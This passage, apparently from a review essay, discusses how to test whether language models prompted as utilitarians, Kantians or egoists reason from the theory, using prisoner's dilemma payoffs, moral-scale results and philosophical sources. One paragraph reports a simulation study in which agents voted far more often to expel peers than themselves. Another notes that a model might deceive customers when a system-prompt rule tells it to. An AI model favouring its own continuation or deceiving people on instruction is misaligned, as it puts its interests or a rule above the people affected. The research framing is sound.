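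The paper's main finding is that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. The finding on harm is well supported, since ten of the 11 models with usable harm scores had a lower average than the public. Scores for beneficence varied much more, as a selection of the results shows.

| Model | Beneficence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
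| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Public | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Some of the most capable models of the time were no more beneficent than the public, and two were less so. Nine of the models, all open-weight, gave similar results when they rated 90 new statements that GPT-4 had written and three experts had checked. All these models are now old, and newer models may behave differently by default. An earlier system was also reluctant to endorse harm. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) tested Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments, and found that it agreed with every beneficence scenario and none of the harm scenarios.

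If a model's default scores resemble Gemma's, a high beneficence score under a utilitarian label is weak evidence that it is reasoning from the theory, because it would have scored high anyway. A rise in its harm score is more likely to come from the label, but a model acting out the stereotype of a ruthless utilitarian would show the same rise. The best evidence on this scale would come from a model with middling default scores that rose on both subscales under the label.

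No published study appears to tell models to be utilitarian and then score them on both willingness to harm some to help others and equal concern for everyone. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead put answers to a moral questionnaire in the prompt, presented them to 12 models, including GPT-5.2, as the models' own, and then gave the models a political test. On average, the models scored 2.35 points further to the economic right and 1.95 points closer to authoritarianism when the answers endorsed utilitarian choices in dilemmas from history than when the answers rejected those choices.

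This direction is surprising because Bentham and Mill, whose theory this is, were prominent supporters of political liberty. It might reflect a stereotype of utilitarians as technocrats. But the questionnaires may be partly responsible. The Oxford scale, which Yuan and colleagues used as an alternative, contains an item in favour of political oppression. When the prompt simply told models that they strongly endorsed utilitarianism, the average shifts fell to 1.29 and 1.03, and their direction was much less consistent across models.

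### Maximising the total in a single round

Games avoid some of these problems because the agent has to act. If points stand for well-being and are worth the same to both players, act utilitarianism requires the move that produces the larger total.

| Game | Other player | Total if agent cooperates | Total if agent defects | Utilitarian move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (T=5) | cooperates | 6 | 5 | cooperate |
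| Standard (T=5) | defects | 5 | 2 | cooperate |
| Variant (T=7) | cooperates | 6 | 7 | defect |
| Variant (T=7) | defects | 7 | 2 | cooperate |

In the standard game, a utilitarian agent should cooperate even with a player it knows will defect, because the two players then get 5 points in total, all of which go to the defector, instead of 1 each. This is a more informative test than cooperation with a stranger, because someone guided by ordinary ideas of fairness would tend to defect against a known defector.

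In the variant, the agent should do the opposite of what the other player does, so its move depends on what it expects. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, the expected total is 6p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − p if it cooperates and 7p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 5p if it defects. It should therefore cooperate when

$$7 - p > 2 + 5p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

An agent that is 80% sure the other player will cooperate should still cooperate, but one that is 90% sure should defect. Cooperating in this game is therefore a clear mistake only if the prompt makes it certain what the other player will do, for example by stating that they have already cooperated.

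The prompt also has to specify that every point adds the same amount of well-being. If well-being were instead the square root of a player's points, mutual cooperation would produce about 3.5 units of well-being and one-sided defection only about 2.6, so a utilitarian would cooperate at T=7. An agent that gave this reason would be reasoning well from a different assumption.

In the public goods game, a utilitarian contributes everything, whatever the others do. In the ten-player example with a multiplier of 3, if one player contributes all ten of their tokens and nobody else gives anything, the contributor ends with 3 tokens and the others with 13 each. The total is 120, compared with 100 if nobody had contributed.

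### When punishment pays

In repeated play, a utilitarian may punish a defector only if doing so raises the total payoff of later rounds by more than it lowers the current round's total. Suppose the other player in the standard game will keep defecting unless the agent defects once, after which both will cooperate for the remaining n rounds. Punishing lowers the total in one round by 3, from 5 to 2, and raises it in each later round by 1, from 5 to 6. Punishment is therefore worthwhile only if n is greater than 3. If it has a 50% chance of working, n must be greater than 6.

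An egoist in the same position has a much easier decision, because defecting against a defector immediately earns 1 point instead of 0, and any later cooperation is a bonus. For a utilitarian, however, tit-for-tat is often too harsh because it punishes every defection at once. Near the end of a game of known length, a utilitarian should accept being exploited.

At T=7, the utilitarian should never punish a steady defector, even though it will earn nothing by cooperating for the whole game. One-sided defection already produces the largest possible total, 7, and getting the defector to cooperate would lower it to 6. Neither the ruthless stereotype of a utilitarian nor ordinary reciprocity predicts this behavior. The argument holds only if nothing outside the game matters. If the defector will later exploit other people in games like the standard one, teaching the defector to cooperate may be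 worth the lower total in this game.

### Keeping rules and trust

Utilitarians also have reasons to follow rules, though the popular image of them leaves these reasons out. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people needn't work out the consequences before each act, because long experience has shown which kinds of act tend to do good. He also counted the loss of trust between people among the harms of a convenient lie. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that ordinary moral rules are roughly what a utilitarian would recommend, and that people may produce more happiness when they don't always aim at it directly. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) separates an intuitive level, where people follow firm principles such as keeping promises, from a critical level, where they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between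 them.

These arguments lead to predictions about games. Suppose an agent has promised to cooperate in the T=7 game and the other player has already cooperated. Breaking the promise adds 1 point to the total. In an anonymous single round with no later effects, a strict act utilitarian should break it. If the same two players have 20 more rounds and promises help them coordinate, the loss of trust could easily reduce the total by more than 1 point, and the agent should keep its word. An agent that breaks the promise in both cases has probably ignored the future, while one that keeps it in both may be following a rule for its own sake.

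The agent may also be a two-level utilitarian. Hare thought people misjudge cases in their own favour and do better by sticking to good principles even when an exception looks attractive. A prompt that just says "utilitarian" doesn't specify whether the agent should reason this way, so its answer key should accept both choices in the anonymous round.

### When two utilitarians get the worse outcome

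Even perfect act utilitarians don't always produce the best result together. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) describes two people who each choose whether to push a button. The numbers below show total well-being, so the two have no conflict of interest.

| | Second pushes | Second doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **First pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **First doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

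If neither agent pushes, each has done what act utilitarianism requires given the other's choice, because pushing alone would lower the total from 6 to 0. Yet the total is 4 units lower than if both had pushed. An agent that expects the other to push with probability p should push if 10p > 6(1 − p), or p > 0.375. Two agents who each put that probability below 0.375 will therefore both hold back, and each will be acting correctly on that belief.

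Under Regan's remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do their part in the best plan for that group. A utilitarian agent in an experiment might reason similarly if it knew the other player was a copy of itself with the same prompt. If it lacks that information, a score of 6 isn't evidence of caricature or bad arithmetic. An experimenter who wants a single correct answer has to tell the agent what to expect from the other player.

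### Varying who bears the cost

A utilitarian has to accept the same harm for the same benefit, whether the harm falls on the agent or on someone else. One stereotype of a utilitarian accepts it more readily when others are harmed, and another when the agent is, so a good test changes only who is harmed. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* includes a dilemma with this structure, in which a car may sacrifice its passenger to spare pedestrians. The passenger is the agent in one condition and another person in the other.

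Many models seem to choose self-sacrifice readily in hypothetical cases. In Ding and colleagues' study, every model diverted the trolley onto itself to save five people, both by default and under the utilitarian label, so the label could not have raised the rate. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* posed a lifeboat problem without assigning a theory. Claude and Gemini offered to give up their places, while Grok assumed it would stay in the boat.

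Models can behave quite differently when the loss has consequences inside a simulation. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents managed a shared fishery and voted on laws, including laws that expelled a member. In seven of eight models, agents were more likely to vote for their own proposals to remove a peer than for their own proposals to remove themselves. One of these models, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for 85% of its proposals to remove a peer and 3% of its proposals to remove itself. In a separate experiment with a fixed law, adding a short note about duty to the community raised agents' approval of their own removal much more than their approval of a peer's. That effect resembles the selfless stereotype more than utilitarianism, although none of Rehm's prompts named a theory.

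Stating the stakes in points is best because it lets the experimenter fix what everyone stands to lose. *ABHBench (2026)* instead casts the model as an android that must decide whether to sacrifice another android for a human, so the right choice for a utilitarian depends on whether androids have any welfare. In the following test, the agent can accept or refuse a plan that takes 4 points from one person and divides a gain between two others.

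| Who loses 4 | Gain to others | Change in total | Utilitarian | Ruthless stereotype | Selfless stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | 6 | +2 | accept | accept | refuse |
| Agent | 6 | +2 | accept | refuse | accept |
| Third party | 2 | −2 | refuse | accept | refuse |
| Agent | 2 | −2 | refuse | refuse | accept |

The last two rows are needed because an agent that accepted every sacrifice would look utilitarian in the first two. The stereotype columns are guesses that a survey would need to confirm. Each agent should decide alone, because *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found that models accept more direct harm for the greater good after discussing a case in groups.

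## Kantian agents: rigid rule-following and the test of universal law

Kant's theory gives people a test to apply to their own maxims, the principles they act on, rather than a list of rules. The test sometimes permits or even requires people to break a rule, so an agent told to be a Kantian can get the theory wrong by being too rigid. Kantians do have a reputation for obeying rules whatever the consequences, and Kant himself argued that we may not lie even to a murderer.

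### Testing a false promise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* follows Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in presenting Kant's Formula of Universal Law as a four-step procedure. Suppose someone who needs money is considering a false promise to repay a loan.

1. They state the maxim: "When I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get the money."
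2. They imagine the maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone who needs money makes false promises and everybody knows it.
3. They ask whether they could act on the maxim in that world. They could not, because no lender would take a borrower's word. The plan needs a practice of trusting promises, and the law would prevent any such practice from existing. Kantians call this a contradiction in conception.
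4. If a maxim survives step 3, they ask whether they could rationally will to live by it in that world. If not, there is a contradiction in the will.

The false promise fails at step 3, so the last step isn't needed. Refusing ever to help anyone passes step 3, because a world where nobody helps anybody is conceivable, but it fails the last step. People need help as infants and when they are ill, so anyone who has aims of their own can't consistently will that nobody ever helps. The problem is the inconsistency, not that they would dislike such a world. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) contrasts Kant's test with the Golden Rule, which is based on how we would want others to act.

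The step at which a maxim fails determines the kind of duty. A contradiction in conception produces a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for convenience. The duty not to make a false promise to get money is an example. A contradiction in the will produces an imperfect duty, which requires us to adopt an end and act on it sometimes and to some extent. We must help others, for example, but the duty doesn't fix whom we help, when or how much.

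Kant regarded the humanity formula, which forbids treating people merely as means, as another statement of the same principle. The formula allows using people in ways they can agree to, as when a taxi driver agrees to take a passenger for a fare. But a lender can't agree to a false promise to repay, because the plan only works if the lender doesn't know about it.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction at step 3. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act would become impossible once everyone acted on it. This works for promising, which depends on a convention, but killing would remain possible however many people did it. On the practical reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose. Olson's example is someone who murders a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely. If everyone who wanted the job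 did the same, the murderer would be the next victim and so could not hold the job securely.

### What the test requires in a prisoner's dilemma

On the practical reading, a player may not defect to take advantage of the other's cooperation, because if everyone acted on that maxim, nobody would cooperate and there would be nothing to take advantage of. But a player might also defect only to avoid ending up with nothing. If everyone did that, each player would get 1 point and so achieve that aim. This second maxim involves no contradiction in conception, though whether it involves one in the will is debatable. Defection can therefore be forbidden or defensible depending on the player's purpose.

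An experimenter can rule out the defensive purpose by telling the agent that the other player has already cooperated. Defecting to gain 2 extra points is then exploitation, and remains so when the temptation rises from 5 to 7. This separates a Kantian from a utilitarian, who should defect against a known cooperator at T=7. However, an agent might defect at T=7 purely to raise the players' combined total. The Kantian verdict on that maxim depends on whether people would still cooperate first if they knew others would respond this way.

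Promises provide a clearer test. If players can send messages before the game, an agent can promise to cooperate so that the other player will, and then defect. This is the false promise from Kant's example, with points instead of money. It violates a perfect duty at any value of T, even in the anonymous round at T=7, where a strict act utilitarian would break the promise.

### Rule worship

The stereotype of a Kantian is better described as rule worship, which means obeying a given rule whatever its justification. Smart (1956) made the phrase well known in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, which criticised utilitarians who judge acts by rules and judge only the rules by their consequences. If following a rule has the best results in 99% of cases, and someone knows for certain that this case is an exception, Smart thought that obeying the rule anyway would be "superstitious rule-worship",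 like sailors trusting an almanac after a reliable calculation has shown it to be wrong.

In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), Smart repeated the charge and suggested that it might also apply to some deontologists, such as David Ross, who treated promise-keeping as a basic duty. He also cited I. M. Crombie's 1953 discussion of rule worship. Smart thought the most plausible interpretation of Kant made him a kind of rule utilitarian, who acts on maxims that a benevolent person would like everyone to follow, though he granted that Kant would have resisted this interpretation.

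Smart's argument is strongest against people whose ultimate aim is happiness but who keep a rule even when breaking it would serve that aim better. A Kantian who refuses to make a useful false promise isn't inconsistent in this way, because happiness was never the reason for refusing. Smart could still call the refusal heartless. But a Kantian adopts a rule only if it passes the test of universal law, rather than taking it over from someone else, and many existing rules fail that test.

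Smart also borrowed a distinction from A. K. Stout that helps in interpreting an agent's explanations. "What if everyone did that?" can express a prediction that others will copy the act, or it can be purely hypothetical. A utilitarian cares about the prediction. A Kantian asks the hypothetical question, as does someone who thinks it wrong not to vote because of what would happen if nobody voted, even though their own abstention will influence no one. An agent that refuses to defect "because others will start defecting too" has therefore given a utilitarian reason, even if its prompt tells it to be Kantian.

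### Unjust rules, harmless conventions and help

Suppose an employer orders a shop assistant to tell customers that a recalled heater is safe. A rule worshipper would obey, while a Kantian would test the maxim of giving false assurances so that customers will buy. That maxim fails as the false promise does, because if all sellers acted on it, nobody would believe their assurances. The assistant might reply that they are lying only to keep their job, a maxim that less obviously defeats itself. The humanity formula rules out the lie more directly, since customers can't consent to a risk that the shop is hiding from them. Some experimenters' prompts equate deontology with company policy, and they therefore prescribe rule worship instead of Kantian reasoning.

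The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about Kant's idea of acting from duty. Kant meant respect for the moral law, not for whatever law happens to be in force. The encyclopedia cites the Jim Crow laws of the American South and the Nuremberg laws of Nazi Germany as morally despicable laws, and says that respect for them could hardly be valuable.

Whether the universal law test permits breaking an arbitrary convention largely depends on whether people could still achieve their purpose if everyone broke it. Suppose an office expects people to write in black ink, and someone uses a blue pen for an urgent note. The maxim of using whatever pen is at hand still works when everyone adopts it, so the test gives no reason to wait for a black pen unless the person has promised to follow the convention. But the maxim of driving on whichever side of the road is quicker fails, because nobody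 would get home quickly if everyone did it.

Rule worship also misses the latitude in the duty to help others. An agent that thinks it must help at every opportunity treats this imperfect duty as a perfect one. In a game of 20 rounds where the agent can give up 1 point to give the other player 3, a Kantian might help in eight rounds or in fifteen, but never helping would be much harder to defend. Kant admitted that even a complete system of duties leaves some decisions to judgment, because moral laws can't cover every small circumstance.

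### The murderer at the door

Kant's reputation for rigidity owes a great deal to his short 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. Benjamin Constant had attacked an unnamed German philosopher for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. In his reply, Kant accepted the example and defended the conclusion.

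Scholars disagree about whether the essay is part of Kant's ethics. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) places it in the philosophy of law. Kant argues in the essay that a right to lie would threaten the possibility of contracts and so wrong humanity in general. The article calls this argument woefully inadequate and traces it to a pamphlet Michaelis published in 1750. On this view, someone can reject the essay's conclusion and keep the rest of Kant's moral theory.

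Korsgaard, in *The Right to Lie* (1986), argued that the universal law test permits lying to the murderer at the door. The murderer presumably hides his intentions, so he assumes that the person who answers doesn't know he is a murderer. Even if everyone lied to people they knew to be murderers, he would still expect an honest answer, and the lie would still protect the friend. The humanity formula is stricter, because a deceived person can't consent to the deception. *Lying, Deception and Kant* summarises her solution as applying the universal law test in all circumstances, and the humanity formula only when one isn't defending oneself or someone else against evil.

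Her argument doesn't cover a murderer who announces his plans. She thought one should refuse to answer him, which is hard to accept if he will respond by searching the house.

The result of the universal law test also depends on which maxim is tested. Alexander Pruss points out in *Kantian Maxims and Lying* that Korsgaard's argument requires the maxim "lie when you believe you are addressing a murderer". Under that law, a murderer who thinks he has gone unrecognised still expects the truth. If the maxim is "lie when you are addressing a murderer", everyone lies to him whether they recognise him or not, so he has no reason to believe anyone. Pruss argues that the liar really acts on this second maxim.

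An agent that tells the murderer the truth is therefore following Kant's published answer, and one that lies can appeal to a leading modern Kantian. A fair answer key has to accept both answers unless the prompt says which reading applies. The most famous Kantian example is thus a poor test of whether an agent is acting out a stereotype.

### Maxims that the test seems to misjudge

Some maxims pass the test when they ought to fail. In a well-known example, a mother kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Sleep and killing would both remain possible if all mothers did this, so the maxim passes on the logical reading. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) repeats a reply based on the practical reading, that the mother needs to be alive in order to sleep, and under such a law her own mother might have killed her as a baby. This gives the right verdict, but it makes the wrongness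 depend on a danger to the mother and leaves out the children.

Other maxims fail when they ought to pass. Someone who dines at five to avoid the crowd has a maxim that would defeat itself if everyone adopted it, but there is nothing wrong with dining at five. The usual reply is that the maxim was badly described. The diner's real policy is to eat when the restaurant is quiet, and if everyone did that, people would eat at different times. Singh discusses a more serious case, the claim that a man may not marry a man because reproduction would stop if all men did so. Kantians often answer that the proper maxim is to marry the person one loves, which everyone can adopt.

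These replies raise another objection, that a person can tailor a maxim until it passes the test. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" can be universalised because so few people are named John Doe. A name is obviously irrelevant, but saying in general which circumstances are relevant takes moral judgment, which the test was supposed to guide.

Tailoring the maxim to the action is a particular worry with language models because they can write a plausible maxim for almost any action. An agent that chooses an action first and then finds a maxim to fit it will still produce an explanation that looks Kantian. One check is to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the other player's name, and see whether they appear in the maxim.

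### The economists' Kantian

Economists have a version of Kantian behaviour that avoids maxims altogether. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, define a player who gives some weight to their own payoff and some to the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do:

$$u_k(x,y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x).$$

Here x is the player's own strategy, y is the other player's, π is the payoff in points, and k, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. At k=0 the player is purely selfish. At k=1 the player ignores what the other player does and chooses the strategy that would be best if both used it. Alger and Weibull call this player *homo kantiensis*.

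In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator gives a utility of 3 at any k, and defecting gives 5(1 − k) + k. With a defector, cooperating gives 3k and defecting gives 1. The player should therefore cooperate

$$\text{with a cooperator if } 3 \ge 5 - 4k, \text{ or } k \ge \tfrac12; \qquad \text{with a defector if } 3k \ge 1, \text{ or } k \ge \tfrac13.$$

A player with k=0.4 should thus cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, the reverse of tit-for-tat. This is because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, while the moral term is the same in both. Few people would expect this of a moderately Kantian player, so an agent that played this way would probably be working from the formula.

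These thresholds apply only if the player must choose one move outright. If players can randomise, two players with the same k always defect up to k=1/4 and always cooperate from k=2/3. Between those values, each cooperates with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k), which is 2/3 at k=1/2.

At T=7, even a player with k=1 shouldn't always cooperate. If both players cooperate with probability x, each can expect

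$$3x^2 + 7x(1-x) + (1-x)^2 = 1 + 5x - 3x^2$$

points, which is greatest at x=5/6. The expected payoff is then about 3.08, slightly more than the 3 points from certain cooperation, because the players occasionally land on the outcomes with a total of 7. The last section's utilitarian changes from cooperating to defecting when the other's probability of cooperating passes the same figure, 5/6. The difference is that the utilitarian responds to the other player and *homo kantiensis* doesn't. Against a known cooperator, the utilitarian defects for certain and *homo kantiensis* still cooperates five times in six.

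An experimenter can't tell from one move whether an agent is randomising in this way. An agent that cooperated with probability 5/6 would still cooperate in all of 20 independent runs about 2.6% of the time, so it would be better to ask the agent for the probability directly.

*Homo kantiensis* doesn't always treat a partner better than a selfish player does. Alger and Weibull describe a game where two players who choose the same option both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first option gets 2 points and the other gets 1. Suppose a visitor comes to a country where everyone picks the first option. A selfish visitor picks the second, so their partner gets 2 points. *Homo kantiensis* picks each option half the time, because that strategy would give both players the most points on average if both used it. Their partner then gets only 1 point on average.

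### Why philosophers may not recognise this as Kant

Alger and Weibull present the second term of their formula as an application of Kant's categorical imperative. They add in a note that the chosen strategy is best only among those that don't assign different roles to different players. A Kantian philosopher could object that the formula ranks strategies by their results. Kant's test is whether a maxim can be a universal law at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him denying that an action's effects can give it unconditional moral worth. The weight k also conflicts with Kant's ethics, which don't allow people to trade a perfect duty against their own advantage.

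The two approaches also differ on how much to help others. Kant's duty to help doesn't specify an amount. In another of Alger and Weibull's examples, a richer person can transfer wealth to a poorer one, and either person could have been the richer one. *Homo kantiensis* gives away exactly half the difference in their wealth, so someone with 10 units who meets someone with 2 gives 4.

The formula is still useful as a declared version of a theory because it gives exact answers that an experimenter can check, and researchers have since trained language model agents on it. Alger and Weibull also claim that evolution favours a particular value of k, but this is more doubtful. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* presents a counterexample and a way to repair the result. That dispute doesn't affect the calculations above, but an agent that follows the formula should be credited with following Alger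 and Weibull rather than Kant.

### Programs that apply Kant's test

Some researchers have written the universal law test as formal logic, which shows how much a maxim has to contain. Singh's system runs in Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs. It represents a maxim as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal, and forbids it if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone adopted the maxim.

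The system proves that lying is wrong, given a definition of lying and the assumption that nobody believes a statement that everyone makes falsely. It also proves that joking is permissible, because a joke can succeed without anyone believing it. A rule against saying false things would forbid both, so the different verdicts depend on the speaker's goal.

Singh's proof about the murderer is less informative. The code lists Korsgaard's assumptions about what the murderer believes, but according to a comment, they are too weak to produce a prohibition and the proof doesn't use them. The program therefore reaches her conclusion without checking her argument. It passes all eight of Singh's tests of faithfulness to Kantian ethics, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two. But Singh wrote the tests and checked the system against them during development, so the result is weak evidence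 that it would handle new cases.

Olson's logic represents a maxim as an act done for a purpose, leaving out circumstances partly to prevent tailored maxims. It proves that false promising, murdering a rival candidate and never helping anyone are impermissible, and it distinguishes contradictions that give perfect duties from those that give imperfect ones. Because maxims include a purpose, cutting someone with a knife to get their job fails the test, but a surgeon cutting a willing patient to save their life passes without a special exception for surgery.

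The proofs depend on what Olson tells the system about the world. One premise is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes a false one. In reality, people still believe promises despite some dishonesty, and Olson acknowledges that the logic will need ways to express "few" and "most". The proof about helping also oddly implies that a person is obliged to help someone in order to have leisure time. Kant thought we should adopt other people's happiness as an end, which is different from helping them for the sake of our own leisure.

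Neither system writes its own maxims, so a person has to choose how to describe the act, and that choice can determine the verdict before the program starts. Olson notes that the logic might permit a murder described as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but leaves out what matters.

Researchers who specify a theory by hand can caricature it too. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, describe four theories, including Kantianism, in a format that a future moral agent could read. They say Kant's method takes a great deal of computation, and they don't apply the universal law test to the trolley problem. They argue instead that a Kantian agent should not divert the trolley from five people to one, because this would treat the one as a mere means. But the diversion would save the five just as well if the other track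 were empty, so the plan doesn't use that person, and "mere means" doesn't obviously describe the case. The objection fits the footbridge case much better, where the person's body stops the trolley.

### Separating rule-followers from universalisers

The formal systems leave it to people to turn a situation into a maxim, but a language model could in principle do this step. Experiments have done little to check whether models do it well. *MoReBench* comes closest, with its expert criteria for Kantian reasoning, but it doesn't test whether an agent's maxims match its choices across a series of games. No published experiment appears to give a model a Kantian prompt, have it state a maxim before each move, and then check both the maxim and the move.

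Such an experiment could use pairs of cases like those below. In the first case of each pair, someone who merely follows rules can reach a different verdict from someone who applies Kant's test. In the second, both reach the same verdict, so an agent can't do well just by breaking every rule.

| Case | Situation | Rule-follower | Universaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The employer's rule is to tell customers that a recalled heater is safe | obeys | refuses |
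| 1b | The employer's rule is to tell customers about the recall | obeys | obeys |
| 2a | The office uses black ink, but only a blue pen is at hand for an urgent note | waits | may use blue |
| 2b | Everyone drives on the right, but the left is quicker | keeps right | keeps right |
| 3a | The agent can gain by breaking a promise to cooperate, and the game has no rule about promises | may break it | keeps it |
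| 3b | As 3a, but the game has a rule against breaking promises | keeps it | keeps it |
| 4a | The rule is to help whenever asked, and the agent has already helped in most rounds | helps | may decline |
| 4b | As 4a, but the agent has never helped and this is its last chance | helps | helps |

Cases 2a and 4a involve permissions, and a single choice can't show whether an agent recognises a permission. A universaliser who helps again in 4a has made no mistake. The experimenter should therefore ask which options are permissible as well. An agent that says it must help every time is treating an imperfect duty as a rigid rule.

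Case 1a can overstate or understate how much a model reasons from Kant's theory. A model trained to be honest may refuse to deceive customers with or without the Kantian label, and one trained to obey its system prompt may deceive them if the employer's rule appears there, whatever it has learned about Kant. The rule is better placed in the story, for example in a memo from a fictional manager.

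## Egoist agents: defecting too often for their own good

Ethical egoism requires people to maximise their self-interest. This often rules out betrayal, because someone who betrays every partner loses what those partners would have given later. An agent told to be an egoist can therefore get the theory wrong by defecting when cooperation would earn it more, like the egoist of popular image, who grabs whatever is on offer and betrays anyone who trusts them.

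### Egoism, greed, rivalry and spite

A player can choose either 5 points each for themselves and another player, or 4 points for themselves and none for the other. An egoist chooses the first option, because 5 is more than 4 and the other player's points don't matter to them. A rival, who wants the widest possible lead, chooses the second. So does a spiteful person, who wants the other player to do badly for its own sake. Two more choices distinguish these motives from one another and from short-sighted greed.

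| Options | Egoism | Short-sighted greed | Rivalry | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each, or 4 for you and 0 for them | 5 each | 5 each | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| 6 for you and 3 for them, or 1 each | 6 and 3 | 6 and 3 | 6 and 3 | 1 each |
| 4 for you today and 4 tomorrow, or 5 today and 1 tomorrow | 4 and 4 | 5 and 1 | 4 and 4 | no preference |

People with any of these motives would defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so you can't tell from that game which motive an agent is acting on.

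Psychological egoism, unlike ethical egoism, only describes people's motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it allows for people who fail to get what is best for them because they are weak-willed or misjudge their interests. Under ethical egoism, those failures are wrong, so an agent that ruins a profitable partnership for a quick gain has acted wrongly even though it may fit the psychological theory.

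### Why an egoist might keep an agreement

The usual egoist argument for cooperation is that everyone needs other people's help, and others won't help people who break promises whenever they benefit from it. But this argument gives an egoist no reason to save a drowning stranger who can never return the favour, or to cooperate with a player who will keep cooperating whatever happens. A faithful egoist agent should exploit that player, so an agent that is nice to everyone hasn't understood the theory either.

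Thomas Hobbes discussed a harder case in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature" (Standard Ebooks edition), a character called the Foole asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit them. Hobbes replies only for cases where the other party has already done their part or some power can enforce the agreement. He argues first that an act that can be expected to lead to one's own destruction isn't reasonable just because it happens to turn out well. Second, nobody can survive without allies, and a person who thinks it reasonable to deceive allies can join or stay in a society only if the others fail to notice, which nobody can safely count on.

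In the same chapter, Hobbes also holds that people who punish should consider the good that will follow, not how bad the past offence was. He calls it cruelty to take revenge with no future benefit. An egoist agent should likewise punish a defector only if it expects to gain from the punishment.

Hobbes's reply is persuasive when others are likely to find out about a defection, but it has little force in an anonymous single round, where the Foole can defect and never meet the other player again. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to cover even this case. It contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who picks the most profitable act each time, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people they expect to be constrained too and defects against everyone else. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument in two steps: acquiring the constrained disposition is rational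 because it gives the highest utility one can practically attain with similar people, and acting on the disposition is rational once one has it.

The main objection is that seeming trustworthy is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that others often can't see a person's real motives or don't care about them, so an egoist can get the benefits of cooperation and still defect when it is safe. Real conversion is also risky, since a converted egoist may have to make a sacrifice that brings no benefit in return.

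How strong the objection is depends on how well people can detect an impostor. Suppose half the players in a series of one-shot standard games are constrained maximisers. They always recognise each other, but with probability q they mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own and cooperate. Constraint then pays at least as well if

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12(1-q) \;\ge\; \tfrac12(1+4q) + \tfrac12 \cdot 1, \quad \text{or} \quad q \le 0.4.$$

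An experimenter could make q close to zero by showing each agent the other's prompt. Without this information, a Gauthier-style egoist has little reason to cooperate with a stranger. Anyone writing an answer key for egoism should state which kind of maximiser it is for. The calculations below are for a straightforward maximiser.

### When cooperation pays

In the standard game (T=5), an egoist defects if there is only one round. By backward induction, an egoist also defects in every round of a game of known length if the other player is equally rational.

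With no known end, the answer depends on d, the chance of another round. Suppose the other player cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. The agent earns 3 points in every round if it always cooperates. If it defects, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-d} \ge 5 + \frac{d}{1-d}, \quad \text{or} \quad d \ge \tfrac12.$$

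Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, which gives the agent another option. It can defect, accept being punished for one round while it cooperates, and then defect again. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − d²). Steady cooperation beats it when

$$\frac{3}{1-d} \ge \frac{5}{1-d^2}, \quad \text{or} \quad d \ge \tfrac23.$$

An egoist therefore needs a longer expected future to keep cooperating under the milder punishment. Against tit-for-tat, the best of the three plans is to alternate when d is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to defect every time when d is below 1/4.

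At d=0.9, the expected totals against tit-for-tat are as follows.

| Agent's plan | Agent's total | Tit-for-tat's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 26.3 | 23.7 |
| Always defect | 14 | 9 |

A rival would choose the last row, which gives the widest lead. That row is a bad choice for an egoist, who would earn less than half as much as by cooperating.

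An egoist shouldn't always cooperate in long games, though. With a temptation of 7, alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 7 points every two rounds, while constant cooperation earns 6. Alternating earns more at every value of d, and at d=0.9 it earns 36.8 points against 30. An agent that cooperates here because "smart egoists cooperate" is still acting out a stereotype.

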